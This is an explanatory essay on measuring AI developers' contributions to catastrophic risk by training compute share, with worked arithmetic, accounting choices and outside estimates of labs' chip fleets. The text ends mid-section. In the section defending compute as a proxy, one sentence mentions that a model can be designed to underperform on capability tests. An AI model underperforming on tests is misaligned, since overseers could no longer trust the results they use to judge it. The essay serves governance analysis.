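# Training compute share as a measure of an AI developer's contribution to catastrophic risk

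## What training compute is and why it is used to divide up risk

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Training compute share is one way to estimate how much each company contributes to the risk of a catastrophe from these systems. It is the amount of computation a company uses to train its models, as a fraction of the amount all the companies in the group use. People who divide up risk this way assign each company the same fraction of the total risk.

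Five is a realistic number of developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the developers that probably have the most computing power, though not necessarily the best models.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm far beyond the scale of ordinary accidents. Writers mostly define it by example. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) mentions new biological weapons, sabotage of power grids and financial networks, and loss of control over AI systems. For scale, Friedman cites $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Estimates of the probability vary widely. Friedman reports a 2023 survey in which the median AI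 expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 percent.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that better estimates of a developer's contribution to risk are hard to make because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence. This difficulty is much of the reason compute is appealing. Outsiders can estimate it, and two people who disagree widely about the total risk can still agree on each developer's share.

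### Counting operations

Training a model means exposing it to a large amount of data and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

Training compute is the total number of operations in the whole training process, measured in FLOP. The nearly identical abbreviation FLOPS refers to a computer's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running it at that speed for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The compute of a training run is that figure multiplied by the number of chips and the number of weeks, then reduced to account for the time the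 chips spend below their rated speed.

There is also a shortcut that needs no information about chips. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, practitioners use the rule

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The 6 has a simple origin. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, another four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the output of some 3,200 A100s running at full rated speed for ten weeks, and real chips fall well short of full speed. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N has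 to be the number in use.

The rule covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Researchers track progress at this stage by the loss, a measure of prediction error. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that follows, the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

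Final training runs are only part of what a developer uses its chips for. Running a model, whether for customers or the developer's own staff, is called inference. R&D compute includes experiments, failed runs and final training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log all of their computing, which they sort into R&D, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. A developer could have a large share of one category and a modest share of another.

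### From a count to a share

Write C(i) for the compute of developer i. In a group of n developers, its compute share is

s(i) = C(i) / (C(1) + C(2) + … + C(n))

Suppose five hypothetical developers use 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train their models. The total is 15 × 10²⁶, so the largest developer has a share of 33 percent and the smallest just under 7 percent. If someone estimates the total chance of a catastrophe at 6 percent, multiplying it by each share assigns 2 percentage points to the largest developer and 0.4 to the smallest. The 6 percent has to be estimated separately, because compute determines only the shares. If all five developers triple their compute, their shares stay the same, even if their models become much more dangerous.

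Friedman's proposal is one possible use for such a number. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would cover the excess, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would approximate riskiness from inputs like compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products. Friedman models this on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits and uses formulas to set what each bank pays. If compute were the only input and the largest of the five invented developers were at fault, the other four would pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the excess. With damages in the trillions, a few percentage points of compute share would be worth a lot of money, so it matters whether compute share reflects riskiness.

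### The reasoning behind the measure

Arithmetic operations are not dangerous in themselves. Getting from a share of operations to a share of risk takes three claims:

1. More training compute produces a more capable model.
2. A more capable model is more dangerous.
3. The danger from several developers forms a total that can be divided among them.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

The evidence is best for the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on tasks. But Heim and Koessler note that models have got worse at some tasks as they grew, and that capabilities can jump, or seem to jump, while loss improves smoothly.

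Developers also differ in algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability they get from each operation. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of capabilities. If a rival used several times as much compute to train a model that was no better, compute share would attribute most of the risk to the rival.

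The link between capability and danger is less certain. Greater capability can increase risk because a model that is good at finding software flaws is more useful to an attacker, and because people rely more heavily on capable models, so more is at stake when one fails. But Heim and Koessler list other factors that matter, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people are able and willing to use it, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. They also acknowledge that some risks fall as models become more accurate and robust, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Training compute also doesn't measure how carefully a developer tests its models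 or guards them against theft.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a case in which one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it and a user causes the harm. Proving what proportion each of them contributed is difficult under existing liability law. Dividing risk by compute share avoids this difficulty by assigning nearly all of it to whoever did the training, but this assumes the proportions more than it measures them. Some of the risk may also not belong to any single developer. Friedman argues that companies cut corners on safety because they expect their competitors to do the same. If that is right, part of the risk comes from the competition between them, and it is not clear what dividing that part by FLOP would mean.

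### The case for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler give probably the best defence of training compute as a stand-in for risk, and much of their argument depends on the flaws of the alternatives. Direct risk estimates would be ideal, but they have little history to draw on and an enormous number of scenarios to cover. Capability tests measure something closer to risk than compute is, but they are expensive, and small changes in prompt wording can shift the results. A developer can also pick flattering tests or design a model to underperform on them.

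Compute does better on these practical points. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to do so when a run will use thousands of chips. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. The figure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same algorithms ends up with a weaker model.

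Training compute also correlates with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024, assuming optimistic rental prices, the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶. They see this correlation as an advantage because it keeps regulatory burdens away from startups and academics. It would also suit a scheme like Friedman's, because the companies with the largest shares would tend to be the ones most able to pay.

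Dividing up risk by training compute makes sense only if compute tracks risk to some degree. Heim and Koessler think it does, because more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, which leaves only a weak link between compute and risk, so they call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

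Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. This argument is weaker now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because RL and the compute used to run models have both grown in relative importance. Heim and Koessler did foresee that pretraining might come to matter less, but expected any shift to be gradual.

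Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support them if regulators design them well, some would avoid them altogether, and some would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. It also notes that training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while statistics on how people use a model may be much more informative but are hard to collect.

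### A filter and a share

Heim and Koessler defend a threshold, a FLOP figure above which a model gets extra scrutiny, as in the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order. They want it to serve only as an initial filter. They compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed some level, and doing a thorough risk assessment only if it has. For AI models, capability tests and risk assessments would follow the initial filter and help determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

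Others who see value in thresholds would limit their use in about the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) holds that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, and *Beyond Training* (2026) still accepts it as a useful pre-screen. Heim and Koessler add that tort law, which determines who pays after harm, should "of course" not depend on compute thresholds. They were writing about thresholds, not shares, but their reasoning also seems to count against using compute alone to set how much each company pays.

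A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models deserve attention as long as models trained with more compute are generally more dangerous. Using a developer's share of compute to measure its share of the risk requires much stronger evidence, because the measure is accurate only if danger rises in proportion to compute, at the same rate for every developer.

Suppose one developer has four times as much compute as another. If danger is proportional to compute, the larger developer accounts for 80 percent of their combined risk. If danger grows with the square root of compute, its share is 67 percent, and if danger grows with the square, 94 percent. A compute threshold set between the two would identify the larger developer in all three cases.

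Mistakes are also easier to correct when compute is used as a filter. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, later tests can clear it, though some effort is wasted. When a developer's share of compute is treated as the final answer, no later test can correct it. Calculating a share also requires a figure for every developer in the group, so one company that hides its compute makes everyone's share uncertain. A company can check whether it crosses a threshold using only its own records.

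A charge based purely on compute share would also give developers no incentive to improve security or do more testing, since neither would lower it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes a similar problem with the fees that US nuclear operators paid for government indemnity, which were calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. Such a fee could affect how large a plant operators chose to build, but could not encourage them to take more care in other ways. Trout does recommend that AI developers pay a fee for each training run based on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. But the price of a given amount of compute would depend on regular surveys of experts about the chance of disaster, so developers could lower their fees by reducing the risks the experts worry about.

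## Choosing which compute to count and what total to divide it by

People can reasonably disagree about both the numerator and the denominator of a compute share. The numerator could be the compute from a developer's largest training run, all its final training runs in a year, all the training it has ever done, its R&D, or its whole fleet of chips, including those that serve customers.

These choices greatly affect a developer's share. Suppose that this year developer A uses 10 units of compute to train one large model, 30 on experiments and 60 on serving customers. Developer B trains four models at 5 units each and uses 50 units on experiments and 10 on serving its few customers. A also used 5 units on final training runs in earlier years, before B existed.

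| What counts | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Final runs this year | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| All final runs so far | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| R&D compute this year | 40 | 70 | 36% |
| Whole fleet this year | 100 | 80 | 56% |

A's share runs from a third to two thirds, even though nothing about either company is in doubt.

If the worry is that one very capable model escapes control, the obvious choice is to count each developer's largest training run. Counting only that run favours developers that spread their compute over several models or put most of it into research. Adding up a year's final runs favours companies that release few models. It also treats ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each as equal to one trained with 10²⁶, which is hard to defend if the danger comes from abilities that only the larger model has.

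A cumulative total makes more sense for risks that build up over time. For example, once a developer lets people download a model's parameters, it can't take them back. Counting cumulatively lowers newcomers' shares, but by less than one might expect, because compute grows so fast. If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, the latest year accounts for 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 3/4 of all the training compute it has ever used.

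R&D compute probably comes closest to measuring how hard a developer is pushing the frontier, because it includes the experiments researchers run to find better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats R&D compute and research labour as the two inputs to software progress. Counting R&D compute favours companies that use most of their chips to serve customers.

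A company's whole fleet of chips is the easiest of these to estimate from outside, but two companies with identical fleets can do very different amounts of training. Counting the whole fleet also favours companies with few customers.

### Compute that simple counts miss

Even for a single model, it isn't obvious which operations to count. The usual method adds pretraining compute to post-training compute, which covers RL and any other later training. A 2025 post by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes how much this method can leave out.

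In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Most policies count only the compute used to train the student, but a full count would also include the teacher's training and the operations the teacher used to produce outputs for the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the teacher's compute budget. Distillation is common at the frontier because small models are cheap to run. Meta, for instance, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

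Including the teacher's compute can cause the opposite error. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distils three students from it, using 10²⁵ FLOP each. The company has used 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus whatever the teacher needed to generate its outputs. If each student's figure includes the teacher's training, adding up all four models gives 20.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The teacher's compute helps explain how capable each student is, but it should be counted only once in the developer's total.

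Synthetic data, or training text written by other models, raises a similar problem. Generating this text took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. That share is unusually high, since phi-4 is known for using synthetic data heavily. The text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it is unclear which company should be held responsible for that compute. Developers also use models to filter and grade data, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 learned partly in practice environments that other models had written, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute. The revoked US executive order did not, and neither do Epoch AI's estimates for individual models.

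The usual counts also omit the compute behind reward models, which score a model's answers during RL. A developer may generate millions of answers to build one. OpenAI researchers gave reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

These omissions don't change anyone's share if all developers leave out the same proportion. If two developers report equal compute but one used an unreported 25 percent more on synthetic data, its true share of their combined compute is 56 percent instead of 50. Counting R&D compute avoids most of these problems, because teacher models, data generation and reward models run on chips that the developer already uses for research. It still misses teacher models that belong to another company.

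The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sets out rules for counting training compute in an *Issue Brief*. Some are uncontroversial. Developers may ignore small terms if this changes the total by less than 5 percent. They should leave out recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. If a company combines several models and trains them further together, they count as one model, while a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two.

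Two other rules can distort shares. The Forum wants every operation to count equally, regardless of its precision. An H100 is rated for about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit could report up to twice as much compute as a rival with the same chips and schedule. The Forum would also exclude discarded versions of a model, because they do not feed directly into the final one. This is reasonable for judging a single model, as the Forum intended, but applied to a whole company it would leave out much of the compute used for research.

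*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes. It calls for accounting standards that close these loopholes without discouraging companies from reducing risk. Counting a company's whole fleet of chips can discourage risk reduction, because a company that uses extra chips for safety tests or monitoring increases its own share.

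### How developers divide their compute

These measures differ widely in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for R&D and half for inference, and a larger share for R&D in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments, not final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. If that was still true of OpenAI in 2025, its final runs took less than a quarter of its compute.

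Anthropic spends more of its compute budget on R&D. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of this went to serving customers.

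These figures allow a real comparison between the two companies. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, of which about $8 billion went to R&D. Anthropic's share of the pair depends on what one counts:

- 34 percent of R&D spending
- 25 percent of inference spending
- 29 percent of all compute spending
- 41 percent of the computing capacity the two had at the end of the year

The last figure does not fit the others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers possible reasons, including that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and that it uses cheaper chips. Whatever the cause, a developer's share measured in dollars is not a reliable guide to its share measured in operations.

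Anthropic published some of its own figures in September 2026, just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each lab report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. The case for reporting compute is partly that it is, in Anthropic's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

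The 6 percent estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* covers only one week, 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes also reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12 percent of R&D compute that week, though press accounts differ on what the 12 percent means. Over such a short period, a large training run starting or stopping could change the figures a lot.

Leaving safety research out of the compute count doesn't change developers' shares of risk if they all devote the same fraction of their R&D compute to it, say 6 percent. If one devotes 6 percent and an equally large rival 20 percent, leaving it out raises the first developer's share of the pair's total from 50 to 54 percent. The rival's share falls by only 4 percentage points, although it does more than three times as much safety research.

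### Audited disclosures

Outsiders know these splits only from press leaks, financial filings and what companies choose to publish. Dean and Larsen have proposed a more dependable system. Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, recording its size in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour) and details such as who started it, what type of chip it ran on and which code and data it used. Human reviewers and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities.

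Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, to include experiments, training, generating and filtering data, and internal inference that supports any of these. They also include work that advances both safety and capabilities, and serving customers if the company later trains on the results. This definition would cover most of the compute that counting model by model leaves out.

The company would convert its chips into a common unit, estimate how much capacity sat idle, and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

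In their made-up example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19 percent to serve customers, 4 percent on classifiers that look for misuse and 4 percent on other R&D. Another 2 percent serves customers but also feeds back into training, and 7 percent is idle. Capabilities work takes 66 percent if it includes the 2 percent that feeds back into training. In a second version, where the company has shifted compute towards customers and safety, capabilities work takes 20 percent.

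Percentages like these do not give a share of risk, because each describes only one company's own compute. Comparing companies would require multiplying each percentage by the size of that company's fleet. Suppose one company has 1 million H100-equivalents (each equal in rated speed to one Nvidia H100 chip) and uses 66 percent of them for capabilities work, while another has 2 million and uses 20 percent. The first uses 660,000 for capabilities work and the second uses 400,000, so the smaller company accounts for 62 percent of the pair's capabilities compute but 33 percent of their total compute.

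The proposal is meant to slow AI development, not to divide up blame. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate compute, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

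A developer's measured compute share depends heavily on how its activities are classified. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but this would remove the allowance for safety research and for serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be far more accurate than what outsiders can manage now, but no company has yet shown that such auditing works.

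### Which developers belong in the total

The denominator can be the combined compute of a handful of leading labs or all the AI compute in the world. The table below uses both for the end of 2025, with Epoch AI's median estimates of each lab's fleet. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share of world if 16 million | Share of world if 12 million |
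|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | 100% | 38% | 51% |

The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The rest of the world's compute probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend posts and adverts.

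Changing the denominator changes how much of the risk is assigned to others, but not how the labs compare with one another. OpenAI has about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic whichever total one uses. If the total chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, OpenAI is assigned 1.7 percentage points when its compute is divided by the five labs' total, but only 0.7 to 0.9 when it is divided by the world total. Much of the difference would go to chips used to recommend videos. The world total is therefore a poor choice for dividing up catastrophic risk, unless one thinks these chips are about as dangerous as the ones that train frontier models.

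Dividing by the five labs' total compute has the opposite fault, because it assigns no risk to anyone else. It leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. Adding one more developer the size of SpaceXAI would lower OpenAI's share from 28 to 26 percent, and adding five would lower it to 19 percent. The best group probably includes every developer whose models could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but deciding which developers qualify requires judging how dangerous their models are, which compute share was supposed to make unnecessary.

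The numerator and denominator also have to cover the same kind of compute. OpenAI used half of its fleet for R&D in 2025. Dividing that half by the five labs' whole fleets gives 14 percent, which is too low because the total includes compute used for inference. Calculating an R&D share requires knowing how every lab splits its compute between R&D and inference, and there is little evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

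Shares also go out of date quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the growth in OpenAI's spending at 3× per year. If each company's compute grew at the same rate as its spending, Anthropic's share of their combined compute would rise from 41 to 48 percent in one year. The world total is growing too. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, You finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024.

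### Rented chips, parent companies and cloud partners

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from companies like Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Counting compute by ownership would give both labs a share near zero, so Epoch AI counts it by use. That is surely right for measuring a developer's contribution to risk. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centers, but owning them will not in itself make its models more dangerous.

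Counting compute by who uses it requires tracking rentals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites. Crediting SpaceXAI with everything SpaceX owns and Anthropic with everything it rents would count Colossus 1 twice.

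Google and Meta are harder cases because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 46 percent of them to DeepMind, but the share could be from 32 to 67 percent. Epoch AI also attributes about 52 percent of Meta's operating fleet to Meta's frontier lab, with similar uncertainty. The boundary between the lab and the rest of the company is unclear even in principle, since DeepMind's research may also improve Google's advertising.

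A court or regulator might prefer to hold the parent company responsible, since the parent decides how to allocate the chips and has the money to pay. But counting Google's whole operating fleet, instead of only DeepMind's part of it, raises Google's share of the five-lab total from 26 to 43 percent and lowers OpenAI's to 22 percent. Google would then be paying for chips that run map and translation software, and for chips that it rents out to Anthropic.

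Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves its models, and books all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft served its models, and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its figure for Anthropic includes the chips cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, while its figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's. Including those Microsoft chips could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25 percent, which would raise its share of the five-lab total from 28 to 33 percent.

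Whether to add the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models depends on what the share is meant to measure. OpenAI can't move those chips to research, so counting them does little to measure how fast it can develop its next model. But a customer who uses an OpenAI model to plan an attack gets much the same help whichever company's chips the model runs on, which is a reason to count them if the share is meant to measure the risk of misuse.

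## Estimating a developer's compute from outside

AI developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most of the numbers used to calculate a compute share are outsiders' estimates. Outsiders can try to estimate either the number of operations used to train one model or the total capacity of a developer's chips. Total capacity is easier to estimate, but it reveals little about the size of any one training run.

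### Counting operations and counting chips

For a single model, the simplest method is the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama Team published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

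Meta gives the same total. That isn't much of a test, since Meta may well have used the same rule.

The number of tokens matters as much as the size of the model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about training data, uses the formula to estimate the compute of a set of small open models, including Qwen3-1.7B at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama-3.2-3B at 1.6 × 10²³. The Qwen model has little more than half as many parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, against 9 trillion for the Llama model. If a model uses only an eighth of its parameters on each token, putting the full number into the formula overstates its compute eightfold.

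The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Each chip is rated at about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision Meta used, and Meta achieved about 400 trillion, a utilisation of 41 percent. The full cluster therefore performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 5.7 × 10²³ per day. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take 67 days.

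So the two methods agree if the chips spent roughly 67 days computing. This is only a consistency check, because the 67 days are calculated from the estimate based on parameters and tokens. But a result of four days or three years would have meant that at least one of Meta's figures was wrong.

An outsider who has counted the chips still needs to know how long the training run lasted, and calendar time is a poor guide because runs get interrupted and may not use every chip throughout. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips, 72 from the chips' memory and 54 from software bugs, and Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage of pretraining. Outsiders normally have to guess utilisation too, which ranged from 38 to 43 percent across the stages. Someone who knew the figures of 16,384 chips and 67 days, but thought utilisation could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent,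 would estimate between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is an error of about a quarter in either direction, which is small by the standards of this field.

### 8-bit and 16-bit operations

Storing numbers with fewer bits makes a chip's arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100's rated 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. Chip specifications list both speeds, so it is easy to use the wrong one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit. Estimating its training compute from the 8-bit speed and Meta's utilisation gives 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the right answer.

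A FLOP figure alone also doesn't show how much hardware a run used. At the speed Meta achieved, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit precision would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The same run in 8-bit, at the same utilisation, would need half as many chips.

The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit speed is wider on newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on LessWrong, notes in backslashN's thread that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Two developers with identical Rubin clusters and schedules could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of four if one trained in 8-bit and the other in 16-bit. Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents, which are based on rated 8-bit speed, so its figures would overstate the capacity of a Rubin fleet for a developer that trains in 16-bit.

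### Estimating models whose inputs are secret

Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,200 AI models, going back to 1950, with their training compute, parameters, dataset size, cost and hardware. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a developer that reveals nothing could have done a larger one. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× per year since 2020. As it usually does, it gives a range that it thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, in this case 4× to 6×.

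When a developer publishes neither the parameters nor the tokens, an outsider has to infer them from something visible, such as prices. Nesov did this for Claude Opus 4.x, a series of large Anthropic models. What Anthropic charges for using a model, combined with guesses about its profit margin and about how efficiently its chips run the model, suggests how large the model is. Nesov arrived at about 650 billion parameters in use per token, and assumed 120 training tokens for each of them. If D is 120 × N, the usual rule becomes

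C ≈ 6 × N × 120 × N = 720 × N²

With N at 650 billion, this gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was Nesov's guess.

Because the calculation squares N, overestimating a model's size by 20 percent overestimates its compute by 44 percent. The ratio of tokens to parameters is even less certain. It was about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B and 4,500 for Qwen3-8B, one of the small models in *UberWeb*. For its largest model, Meta stayed close to the ratio that its experiments predicted would make the best use of its compute. It deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than that ratio implies, which makes them better for a given running cost. An outsider can guess the best ratio for compute, but a developer may have good commercial reasons to depart from it.

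### Epoch AI's estimates of whole fleets

A developer's fleet of chips leaves more evidence than a training run does. Data centers show up in satellite images and building permits, and the chips inside them show up in electricity use and financial filings. On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI released its AI Chip Users explorer, which estimates how much computing capacity five labs had at the end of 2025.

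| Lab | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip purchases, with a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip purchases, with a guess at the lab's part |
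| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

Epoch AI's methodology page, which shows the current run of its model, lists a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The other four medians are the same.

All of these figures describe December 2025, and the fleets have grown a lot since. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that the company's compute spending for 2026 would come to $50 billion, about three times its 2025 total. Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026 but thinks this spending implies that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple.

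The estimates measure the computing capacity available to each lab, not the computation it performs. Epoch AI doesn't try to model how many chips sit idle.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over time. Its year-end figures were 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI turns the last figure into a number of chips as follows:

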